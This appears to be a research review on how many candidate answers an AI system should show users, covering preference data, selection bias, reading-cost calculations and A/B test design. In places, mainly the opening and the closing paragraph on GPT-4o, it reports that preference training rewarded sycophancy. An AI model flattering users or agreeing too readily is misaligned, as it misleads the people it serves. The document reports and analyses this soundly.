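In *PRISM-X*, every extra 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. After allowing for length, people gave higher ratings to specific answers, but also to sycophantic ones, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Each additional point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Models that Kirk and colleagues had trained on people's earlier preferences scored half a point higher on sycophancy than the original model. The increase is modest, but it could compound if a developer trains each new model on users' preferences.

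Not every set of picks has this problem. In the English part of Community Alignment, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one about as often as it was less agreeable (16.5% of comparisons versus 15.7%). This may be because the raters hadn't written many of the prompts themselves, whereas people in *PRISM-X* were discussing their own values and feelings. Lambert mentions a suggestion, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, to avoid rewarding flattery by having someone other than the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers. But that rater would lack the writer's knowledge of the situation, such as what the tenant's landlord is like.

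The developer could instead ask her a week later whether the heating is back on. Her answer would be much closer to what matters, but few people would reply, and the result would depend on the landlord and the plumber as well as the email. Similarly, Han and colleagues could predict hearts well, but warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, are much harder to model.

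### Whose preferences go unrecorded

When few people respond, those who do may be unusual. Suppose 70% of tenants prefer a courteous email and 30% prefer a cold one, but the second group is angrier and so more likely to respond. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second respond, 56% of the recorded picks favour the cold email. Having ten times as many users would make that figure more precise but no more representative. Showing many long drafts probably makes the bias worse, because people who are short of time or reading in a second language are more likely to give up.

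The obvious way to correct for an unrepresentative set of users is to pay a balanced group of raters. Community Alignment drew on 3,603 raters in five countries and includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This approach is expensive, and paid raters still aren't choosing a response to a problem of their own, as a tenant with a broken boiler would be.

A cheaper method is to let an AI model guess the preferences of people who weren't asked. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI guesses some people's preferences better than others', and that collecting whatever feedback most improves average accuracy can leave a group badly represented. Their method uses a limited budget to collect feedback from people whose preferences the AI guesses badly and from any group the developer wants to favour. In tests on invented people with synthetic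 preferences, labelling 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on the true preferences. Kirk and colleagues' simulated users, which stood in for real people, picked the person's favourite out of four only 40% of the time, even after reading that person's own conversations.

### Collecting better picks

Putting the drafts in random order is easy and removes the systematic advantage of the top positions, but it still leaves false comparisons with drafts the user never read. Suppose everyone who reads draft A picks it, but half of users read only the first two of four drafts. With random order, A gets 750 of 1,000 picks and each of the others gets about 83, so A appears to win 90% of its comparisons when it should win all of them. Random order also prevents a system with a good ranking from consistently showing its best draft first.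 A developer could limit this problem by shuffling only a small share of screens and learning from the picks on those.

A developer who records which drafts the user saw can remove the false comparisons. In the example of 1,000 picks, the developer would drop the 1,000 comparisons with unread drafts and keep the other 2,000. Search engines faced the same problem with clicks. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of people using a search engine and concluded that clicks are informative but biased. A click was poor evidence that a result was good, but reasonable evidence that it was better than the results the person had looked at and skipped.

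However, a draft can be on the screen without anyone reading it. Chang and colleagues found that people's mouse movements followed their gaze closely on medium and long answers, which they have to scroll through, but only weakly on short ones. Adding mouse and gaze data raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 55% to 64%, which is still far from reliable. People may also object to the tracking. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgments at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences without asking at 53.

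Showing two answers at a time makes users more likely to read everything, but each screen yields less data. A thousand users who each read two drafts give 1,000 sound comparisons. Four drafts would leave 2,000 with perfect logging, though users would also read more. Two-answer screens are most informative when the developer can link several choices by the same person. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks exactly like one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 result. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. The researchers also cite a proof that, again under certain assumptions, picks from three answers can reveal far more about the range of preferences than picks from two.

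A developer can also ask for both the best and the worst answer. With four answers, this shows the user's preference in five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The extra click raises the maximum information from 2 bits to 3.6. But the person must read all four answers carefully, and the tenant has no reason to name the worst email once she has found one to send, so this format suits paid raters better.

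A "no difference" button spares people from inventing a preference, which was the complaint in *Stupid Feature*. Users need this button more as models improve. In the data for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply over successive batches. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, offered "Equally good" as a choice, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* let raters say that neither response was valid. A product could offer both choices to separate pairs of good responses from pairs of bad ones.

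Either button also lets a hurried user skip the choice, and some people will press it even when they have a preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Developers often leave out such weak preferences anyway. Meta discarded pairs with similar answers when it trained Llama 3, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" judgments to test its models. The remaining data is more reliable, but it excludes close calls, such as most choices between two decent emails to a landlord.

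## Setting the number and the layout

To set k, a developer needs to estimate how much the candidates differ in value (σ), how well users can tell which is better for them (ρ), and how much effort it takes a user to read one more. The developer can get the first two from the checks described earlier and the third by timing people as they read. The developer then adds candidates while the next one is worth more than the effort of reading it, and only then chooses the layout.

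### Weighing gain against cost

Each extra candidate adds its increment in the best-of-k table multiplied by ρ × σ. Suppose ρ = 0.6 and σ = 1, so that everything is in units of one spread. The last three columns show the total gain minus a penalty for reading each candidate beyond the first.

| Candidates (k) | Added by the last one | Net gain at a cost of 0.10 each | At 0.15 | At 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
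| 1 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 | **0.14** |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | **0.21** | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.11 | **0.32** | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.43 | −0.88 |

The best number is four if reading each candidate subtracts 0.10 from the user's gain, three if it subtracts 0.15 and two if it subtracts 0.20. If ρ is only 0.3, the second candidate adds 0.17, so the user does best with one if reading each candidate subtracts 0.20. These inputs are illustrative, and no study has measured all three for a real product.

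Showing one candidate more or fewer than the best number makes little difference. With a penalty of 0.10, three, four and five candidates give almost the same net gain, while ten are hardly better than one. A team that can't decide between three and four can safely pick three.

A team that has only rough estimates can check how far its answer depends on them. This table gives the best k for a range of values:

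| Cost of one more candidate | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Having to choose may also bother a user, however many candidates there are. At 0.10 per candidate and ρ = 0.6, she can gain at most 0.32 from choosing. If the interruption outweighs that gain, one candidate is best, even though the second looked worthwhile on its own.

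The calculation assumes that the candidates are in no particular order. If the system puts its best candidate first, the others are worth less than the table shows, and the two-answer rule from the discussion of worse decisions is a better guide.

### What it costs to read one more

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combines 190 studies and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a user needs over eight minutes to read five 400-word answers but only about ten seconds to read five eight-word titles.

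People read more slowly when they are deciding whether to use an answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave people 200-word recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and told them to check each one against a list of requirements. People who received a recommendation straight away spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing it. Reading it at Brysbaert's speed would take 50 seconds. A developer should therefore time real users rather than estimate reading time from word counts.

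The effort of reading an option and the spread in quality also have to be in the same unit, and for drafts, editing time is a convenient one. Suppose the time the tenant would need to fix a draft has a standard deviation of five minutes. At the average reading speed, she reads a 150-word draft in 38 seconds, or 0.13 spreads, so with ρ = 0.6 she should see three drafts. At the speed of the people who were checking recommendations, she takes a minute, or 0.20 spreads, and should see two.

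Counting only editing time leaves out what happens after she sends the email. If a good draft is worth an hour more to her than a typical one, and each draft takes a minute to read, the same calculation favours more than fifteen drafts. But it assumes that she would read the fifteenth as carefully as the first. When a lot is at stake, her time is probably better spent judging three drafts well, with help, than reading fifteen.

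How search effort grows with the number of options matters even more than how large it is. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) assumes that the effort of searching n products grows with the logarithm of n, so going from five products to ten adds no more effort than going from one to two. With ρ = 0.6 and an effort of 0.10 for the second candidate, that assumption would justify showing over a thousand candidates instead of four.

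A logarithm may suit shopping results, most of which people dismiss at a glance, but the tenth email takes as long to read as the second. In the paper's worked example, the best number of recommendations for products with 15 features is 15, although the paper's formula, with the exponent it reports, gives about nine. The paper also assumes that the user always finds the best product on the list, so 15 is too high for anyone who doesn't.

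### Four examples

These inputs are guesses, chosen to show how the best number changes with the task:

| Task | ρ | Cost of one more, in spreads | Added by the second | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1 |
| A logo | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 9 |
| A personal letter | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 3 |
| A code change that someone must review | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1 |

Someone who asks a factual question, such as when a railway opened, usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so she gains almost nothing from choosing between several. A link to a source would help her more than a second answer.

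The exception is a question with several meanings. Someone who asks who won the last World Cup might mean the men's or the women's, and each has a different correct answer. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trains a model to vary its layout with the number of meanings. With two or three, the model lists each one with a short answer. With about four to eight, it lists the meanings without answers, and with more than that it replies with an open question. The researchers chose these cut-offs when they built their training data, so the numbers are a sensible starting point rather than a finding.

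A grid of nine is reasonable for logos, because people can tell in seconds whether they like a picture. Six would give about 95% of the net gain from nine, and four about 83%.

The main reason to stop at six logos is that ρ may fall as people start to skim. Xu and colleagues also recommend limiting how many designs appear at once, but they point to a working-memory limit of about seven items, which is a weak argument here because nobody has to remember logos that stay on the screen. They also noticed that many participants rejected unconventional designs as soon as they saw pictures of them. A client choosing a logo may do the same, so it could help to show her each one in use, on a shop sign or a letterhead, before she rules any out.

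**A personal letter.** Suppose a man wants to write 250 words to a friend whose father has died. He knows his friend well, and the drafts can differ in ways that matter to him. One might share a memory of the father, another might offer practical help, and a third might be very short. Three drafts are worth reading, and he may well use a sentence from each. The tenant's email is similar, but she hardly knows her landlord, so her ρ is lower and two drafts may be enough.

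**A code change.** Reviewing a 200-line change can take a programmer longer than reviewing all the other examples together. A second version has to be much better to justify a second review, and the programmer can't always tell from the first review whether it is. It makes more sense for the system to generate several versions, discard those that fail automatic tests, and show one. If two of the versions that pass take different approaches, the system can describe the difference in a sentence before the programmer reads the second.

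For people who don't program, ρ may be close to zero. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users reviewed an AI's analysis of how to increase sales. The AI had considered only amounts of advertising and other spending that the company had tried before, which ruled out the obvious idea of spending more than ever. Spotting this took no technical knowledge, but every participant missed it. The researchers suspect this was because the decision was buried in a paragraph, or because people had trouble imagining an alternative. If the second explanation is right, a contrasting version could help such users notice a flaw, even if they couldn't say which version was better.

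### Showing less text at a time

Once developers know roughly how many candidates are worth having, they have several ways to avoid showing them all in full.

**One answer, with others on request.** This lets each user stop at a different point. She should request another draft if the improvement she can expect is worth more than the effort of reading it. For a user who judges perfectly, that improvement depends on how good her best draft so far is:

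| Best draft so far | Expected improvement from one more |
|---|---|
| One spread below average | 1.08 |
| Average | 0.40 |
| Half a spread above average | 0.20 |
| One spread above average | 0.08 |

If the effort of reading each draft is equivalent to losing 0.20 spreads, she should read until she finds a draft at least about half a spread above average. She then reads about three drafts on average and gains 0.69 spreads after subtracting the reading effort. The best fixed number is also three, but it gains her only 0.45 spreads because she can't stop after a good first draft or keep reading when the first three are poor.

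In practice the advantage is smaller. She has to wait for each draft unless the system prepares them in advance, and the model may repeat itself. She also has to know how good a typical draft is, which a new user won't know. The tenant might accept the courteous email because nothing on the screen shows that she could ask for a colder one. Labelling the button "Try a firmer version" instead of "Regenerate" would make that option clearer.

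Showing short summaries before full answers saves reading time. Five 15-word summaries and one full 400-word answer take about two minutes to read, while five full answers take over eight. The prototype that preceded *LLMartini* put summary cards from several models side by side and pinned one model's card to the top as the default.

A summary also hides detail, so ρ will be lower. Suppose it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but each extra summary reduces the net gain by 0.02, compared with 0.15 for each extra full answer. Five summaries then give a net gain of 0.39, compared with 0.21 from three full answers. Summaries work when the important difference fits in a line, such as "sets a deadline of Friday" or "asks politely and sets no deadline". They fail if the difference is in the details, such as a bug in a program or an invented legal duty in an otherwise good email.

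**The system could offer a recommended answer and one contrasting answer.** For example, it could mark the courteous email as its suggestion and add a cold one, with a note that it sets a deadline and may annoy the landlord. The tenant would learn that she has a decision to make about tone, and would have only one extra draft to read. The label should also reduce the risk that she abandons the better email by accident, but only if she takes it seriously and the ranking is good. The second draft has to be one that some users would want, because reading a draft included only to make the first look good would waste her time.

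*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) finds a suitable answer in a pool of 20 texts or 40 images by asking the user to compare two at a time. The paper argues that this is less of a burden than choosing from the whole pool, because each decision is small. However, a simple knockout tournament among 20 emails would still require the user to read all 20. Comparing pairs saves reading only if the system learns enough from the early choices to skip most of the pool.

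### Asking a question first

When it's unclear what a user wants, a system can ask her instead of offering several options to cover the possibilities. Dong and colleagues treat these as substitutes, since the more she explains, the fewer options she needs to see. In their model, if the system draws options from its estimate of what she wants, it is often best to combine some explanation with several options. If the system can also adjust how closely it follows what she said, the best plan is to rely only on explanation or only on multiple options, whichever takes less effort.

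*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to ask the user a question. The system estimates how much the user's reply would improve its answer, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange. Otherwise, it answers straight away.

Suppose a chatbot estimates a 60% chance that the tenant wants a firm email and a 40% chance that she wants a friendly one. The right tone is worth 10 points to her, and the wrong tone is worth 4. She loses 1 point by answering a question, 1.5 by reading a second draft, and 2 by reading a wrong draft and having it corrected.

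| What the chatbot does | Average value to her |
|---|---|
| Writes the firm email, with no chance to correct it | 7.6 |
| Shows both emails at once | 8.5 |
| Asks first, then writes one email | 9.0 |
| Writes the firm email and corrects it if she objects | 9.2 |

Asking is much better than guessing when the user can't correct a mistake, but slightly worse when she easily can. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern in tests. When users could correct an answer afterwards, their system often determined that a question would add nothing. In a household-planning task where users couldn't make corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. But language models played the users, so the tests didn't account for the annoyance questions can cause.

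*SpecEval* (2025) quotes a similar rule from OpenAI, which says its models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The assistant should usually attempt an answer before asking. Exceptions include cases where a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse.

A question works only if the user already knows what she wants. The tenant can quickly say "firm", but she may not know how firm until she has read a firm email, and then she would learn more from two drafts than from a question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) concludes that no single format suits every user and application. Its approach puts each interpretation next to the resulting answer, so the user can see what the model assumed.

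Questions also change how carefully people read the answer. Zheng and colleagues divided 180 people into two groups. One answered two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation, and the other received the recommendation directly. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
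| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations, both correct and flawed. They were about as good as the others at telling the two apart, since the gap in acceptance was 24 points for them and 22 for the others. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations matched preferences they had just stated, while the other group's followed preferences that the researchers had picked at random.

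The mistakes they missed were mostly in the parts they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, someone who said she wanted to install a smart lock herself might accept one that she could install but that would arrive in two weeks when she needed it in one. Similarly, a tenant who has just chosen a "firm" email may not notice that it gives the wrong date for the breakdown. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should more thoroughly check the parts of its answer that it asked the user about.

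### Letting a model choose

A developer can have a model pick one candidate from many, so that the user doesn't have to read the options or answer questions. The choice gets harder for models as the list grows.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on lists that each contained one correct answer. When the number of possible diagnoses for a patient rose from 5 to 160, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 77.5%. The accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, fell from 85% to 9%. Some decline is natural, since a longer list contains more plausible wrong answers and the accuracy of random guessing falls from 20% to under 1%. But the models also showed a position bias unrelated to the difficulty of the question. With 160 diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere.

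Longer prompts don't explain most of the decline, because adding thousands of words of irrelevant text without adding options changed accuracy far less. Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose within small groups and then among the winners, or choose several times from shuffled lists. Either method raised its accuracy with 160 options by about 20 points. A system that picks from twenty emails could choose the best email in each of four groups of five, then choose among those four.

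The same weakness appears in a task a spreadsheet could do. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) told a model to pick the cheapest home from a list where every home met the user's requirements. The model did so 93.7% of the time with 10 listings, but only 53.5% with the longest lists. When the user's criterion is a number, ordinary code should do the sorting.

These tasks had right answers, whereas choosing an email for someone means predicting their taste. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied how people's choices change when a model makes them. First, for each of 1,000 people, the researchers had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages the person already followed. The model leaned towards the more popular page, but the effect was small (d = 0.21), and smaller still (d = 0.08) when the model had a description of the person.

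In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and GPT-5-mini chose the same number for each person. With no information about the person, its choices were far less distinctive than people's own (d = 2.20). With a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations, its choices were more distinctive than the person's own (d = 0.74). These personalized choices were spread about as evenly across genres as the person's own, but were slightly less varied when measured by embeddings (d = 0.18). Models therefore make people's choices more alike when they have no information about the user, but a model that has such information may keep giving the user similar items.

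A model with no information about the tenant's preferences will probably pick the draft email that most people would like. That is fine if her taste is typical, but if she is in the minority who want a cold tone, the system may write such an email and discard it before she sees it. It is therefore safer to have a model remove broken or duplicate drafts than make the final choice, unless the request or the user's history makes clear what the user wants.

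### Tools for comparing answers

If people choose badly from several full answers, better tools might raise their ρ or reduce the effort of reading. The evidence for such tools is modest so far.

Swoopes and colleagues tried highlighting similar sentences in colour, but it made no significant difference. They suggest that working out what the colours meant may have taken as much effort as the colours saved. For the tenant's emails, it would be more useful to highlight what differs, such as the deadline that appears in only one of them.

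Another approach is to score each answer automatically. Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, worked with specialists who build a digital textbook with a chatbot. Twelve of them each picked the better chatbot reply in 30 pairs. For half the pairs, the screen also showed which of 20 quality measures, such as accuracy or readability, each reply had failed.

With the measures, agreement between the specialists rose from 0.40 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both figures are below the usual standard of 0.67. The median time per pair rose from 63 to 80 seconds, although half the specialists were no slower. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better choices, because people also agree more when they all follow the same number on the screen.

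Some of them did just that. One said they would sometimes pick the reply that passed more of the measures, and Coscia and colleagues call the count of failures a "fast but unreliable heuristic". On average, people leaned towards the reply with fewer failures when they could see the measures, though the difference from the other condition was within the margin of error. A count treats every failure as equally serious, so an email whose only fault was an invented legal deadline would beat one that was slightly too long and slightly too formal.

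Other specialists ignored the measures, often because they didn't match the instructions for judging replies, and some stopped trusting a measure after seeing it make a mistake. Most looked at the measures only after reading the replies, and several used them as a checklist of things they might have missed, which seems the best use for them. A product could let the tenant read her drafts first and then point out specific facts, such as "only this one mentions the nine days without heating", without giving each draft a total score.

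### Letting users change the number

A developer sets k, the number of options, for an average user, but the factors that determine the best number vary from person to person. Each draft takes more time and effort for someone reading in a second language, or for someone who uses a screen reader and can't skim. Another user may have an hour to spare and a very important letter to write. The system doesn't have most of this information, but the user already knows it. There is a good case that users are entitled to control the number, since extra drafts take up their time.

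A button makes it easy for users to ask for more options. Letting them ask for fewer gets less attention, although extra drafts take time to read whether or not the user wanted them. A user who always takes the first draft should be able to switch the others off, and one who dislikes being asked which of two replies is better should be able to opt out permanently. If the developer needs those comparisons for training, it can openly ask for them as a favour.

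Users should be able to set the number of options separately for each kind of task, since someone may want six logos but only one answer about train times. Few people change settings, so the default still matters, and more people will find a button next to the answer than a setting in a menu.

When a user asks for one answer, the system should stop varying its drafts to cover different tastes and give her the draft most likely to suit her, rather than the first of the usual three.

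## Testing the number on real users

The calculations so far depend on estimates of σ, ρ and reading effort, and any of the three could be wrong. A product team can check its answer by assigning users at random to different values of k and comparing the results. (Companies call such an experiment an A/B test when it compares two versions.)

### Why two groups are not enough

Suppose average satisfaction is 4.0 out of 5 with one answer, 4.4 with three and 4.0 with eight. A team that tested only one and eight would find no difference and would wrongly conclude that the number doesn't matter. This can happen with any outcome that rises and then falls, as purchases did when Long and colleagues varied the number of products in Alibaba's messages.

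A reasonable first test is to show 1, 2, 4 or 8 answers to different groups of users. Doubling puts most of the groups at the low end, where each extra answer adds most. If 4 does best, the ideal number may still be 3 or 5, which a second test can check.

The team should randomize by user rather than by request, and keep each user in the same group throughout the test. Otherwise, a user might get eight drafts on Monday and one on Tuesday, and judge Tuesday's draft against Monday's eight.

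The test should also count every user from the moment of assignment. If it counts people only once all their drafts have loaded, it will miss those who gave up waiting for eight drafts. Unexpected group sizes are a sign of this kind of fault. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wikimedia test in which a donation box with round corners seemed to do 15% worse than a square one. Because of a bug, the round version's share of the data had drifted between 50% and 100%, when it should have stayed at 50%. In a test with 33,600 users in four groups, each group should have 8,400, give or take about 80, so a group of 8,000 means something is broken.

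### What a higher pick rate leaves out

The share of users who pick an answer is the easiest thing to measure, but it should rise with k by chance alone, as in the jam example from Dean and colleagues. A higher pick rate therefore doesn't show that users are better off.

The next table gives an invented example that allows for some overlap between drafts. A draft saves the tenant five minutes of writing if she uses it, and she reads every draft on the screen at 238 words a minute.

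| Drafts (k) | Tenants who use one | Average writing time saved | Reading time | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 44% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 54% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The pick rate doubles between one draft and eight, but the average tenant goes from saving about a minute to losing two. The table doesn't include draft quality, which the team also has to measure because a draft picked from eight may be better than one picked from two.

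Pick rates can mislead even when k doesn't change. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep.

### Six other measures

The **edits a user makes after picking a draft** show how far it was from what the user needed. But a user in a hurry may send a bad draft unedited, and pasting in the deadline from another draft counts as an edit even though the user got a better result by combining the two.

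**Time** is hard to interpret. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a preregistered study, compared people who saw one data analysis with people who saw several. The second group spent longer and reported more wasted effort. They probably also put in more of the effort that helps people understand, though that effect was small and less certain. If the tenant spends three minutes on a screen of drafts, she may be confused, or she may be thinking about tone for the first time.

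Some **requests for new answers** look like rejections but come from users who accepted the previous answer. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes someone who searched for a conference poster layout, spent 43 seconds on the AI-written overview, and then searched for a colour scheme for a two-column poster. The user had apparently adopted the suggested layout and moved on to the next step. These requests should also fall as k rises, simply because the alternatives are already on the screen.

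**Returning to the task** is ambiguous too. If the tenant comes back two days later for a sterner email, the first one may have been badly written, or the landlord may have ignored a good one. If she doesn't return, the heating may be working, or she may have given up on the chatbot.

**Blind ratings of the chosen answer** come from people who don't know how many drafts the user saw. They are useful because users' own ratings can depend on how the experience felt. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people rated a model more highly if it met their expectations or left them feeling more capable. Their performance on the tasks didn't predict the change in their ratings. Choosing between four drafts could make the tenant feel more capable without improving her email.

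But outside raters miss what only the user knows. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three people read conversations with an AI assistant and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' own. So even raters who agree closely with each other may not have judged the email as the tenant would.

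Measuring **satisfaction a day later** gives users time to find out whether the answer worked. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again about 44 hours later, when a related email arrived. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The study had only eight participants and mostly covered homework, so it shows that delayed ratings can differ from immediate ones, but not by how much they usually do.

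Next-day satisfaction is probably the best main measure because it can reflect both the effort of choosing and at least some of the result. The team should choose its main measure before the test starts, or it will be tempted to report whichever one improved. It should also compare response rates between groups. If 20% of the one-draft group reply and only 12% of the eight-draft group do, the two sets of replies may come from different kinds of people.

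None of these measures directly shows whether users can tell good answers from bad ones. To test that, a team can run a smaller study with paid participants and an invented landlord. It could put a wrong date in half the drafts and see whether people choose those more often as k rises. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) similarly gave students eight AI writing suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed, and recorded which they accepted. A team running its own study should try the screen on a few people first, because a configuration error in the student experiment stopped one group from selecting several suggestions, and the researchers couldn't analyse that group's choices.

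### How many people the test needs

The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for an average such as satisfaction:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

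Here n is the number of people per group, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across users (not the spread between one user's drafts). The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570.

For a percentage, 2p(1 − p) replaces 2σ², where p is the average of the two percentages. Telling 30% from 32% requires an n of 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 × 7.85 / 0.02², or about 8,400. A common correction for counting people in whole numbers raises this to about 8,500.

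| Difference to detect | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 1,570 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 | 25,100 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,380 | 5,500 |
| 30% and 32% | 8,400 | 33,600 |
| 30% and 31% | 33,300 | 133,000 |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of people you need. The earlier cost calculation suggests what differences to expect. With ρ = 0.6 and a reading cost of 0.10, four drafts beat one by 0.32 spreads and beat two by 0.08. If drafts for the same request correlate at 0.75, a spread is half the overall standard deviation, so these differences become 0.16 and 0.04 overall standard deviations. A test with 1,570 people per group would very probably detect the first, but detecting the second would take about 9,800 per group. A small team can therefore find out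 whether to offer a choice at all, but may not be able to find out whether two drafts or four are better.

Four groups also make six pairs to compare, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 20%. Dividing the 5% threshold by six solves this, but raises the required sample from 1,570 to about 2,420. Naming one or two important comparisons in advance needs a smaller sample.

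These figures are numbers of people, because several requests from one person aren't independent evidence. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the ordinary formula gives a required sample of 1,440 website visits, but the correct calculation gives 949 users, who would make nearly 4,000 visits. In one of their real tests, the correction increased the planned length from one week to four.

A test that is too small can also produce a large false result. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published finding, based on 919 visits, that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55%. They repeated the comparison on three websites with about two million or more users each and found increases of 0.2% to 0.7%, none of them statistically significant.

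Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) explain in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* why a statistically significant result isn't 95% certain to be real. If one in five changes helps, about 11% of significant improvements are false when tests have 80% power, and about 33% are false when they have 20% power. If showing eight drafts appears to double satisfaction among 150 users, the team should repeat the test before relying on the result.

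### What can spoil the comparison

**Worse drafts in larger sets.** If a system ranks its drafts, the eighth is usually worse than the first, and a model that writes eight in one reply may write all of them less well. Users could then do better with two drafts than with eight because the eight are worse, even if they don't mind reading that many. To separate the effect of quality from the effect of number, the team can generate eight drafts for everyone in the same way and show each user a random selection of one, two, four or all eight.

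Random selection matters because a small set's results depend on which options it contains. Dean and colleagues imagine a range of 24 jams in which 23 are gooseberry, which 10% of people like, and one is strawberry, which everyone likes. A small set would sell to 10% or 100% of shoppers depending on whether it included the strawberry. However, a real product with k = 1 would show its best draft rather than a random one, so the team still needs to test each number in the form it would release.

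**Changes in speed.** If one draft in ten takes more than ten seconds, a user waiting for all eight drafts has a 57% chance of waiting more than ten seconds. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange reduced the chance that a user asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points.

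The way text appears also affects how users judge it. The website showed some answers as the model wrote them and others all at once from storage. Identical answers won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant versions superficial or incorrect. A team that streams a single draft but shows eight as finished blocks could mistake this effect for choice overload. It should display drafts the same way in every group and make the waits equal in at least one version of the test.

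The test should run for several weeks so that the team can compare the same users' early and late results. Users may enjoy getting eight drafts in the first week and find it tiresome by the fourth. Experience can also make users more receptive to extra options, and Zhang and Xu suggest that a firm might offer few options while a product is unfamiliar and add more as customers learn about it.

Early approval misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI later said its A/B tests had seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

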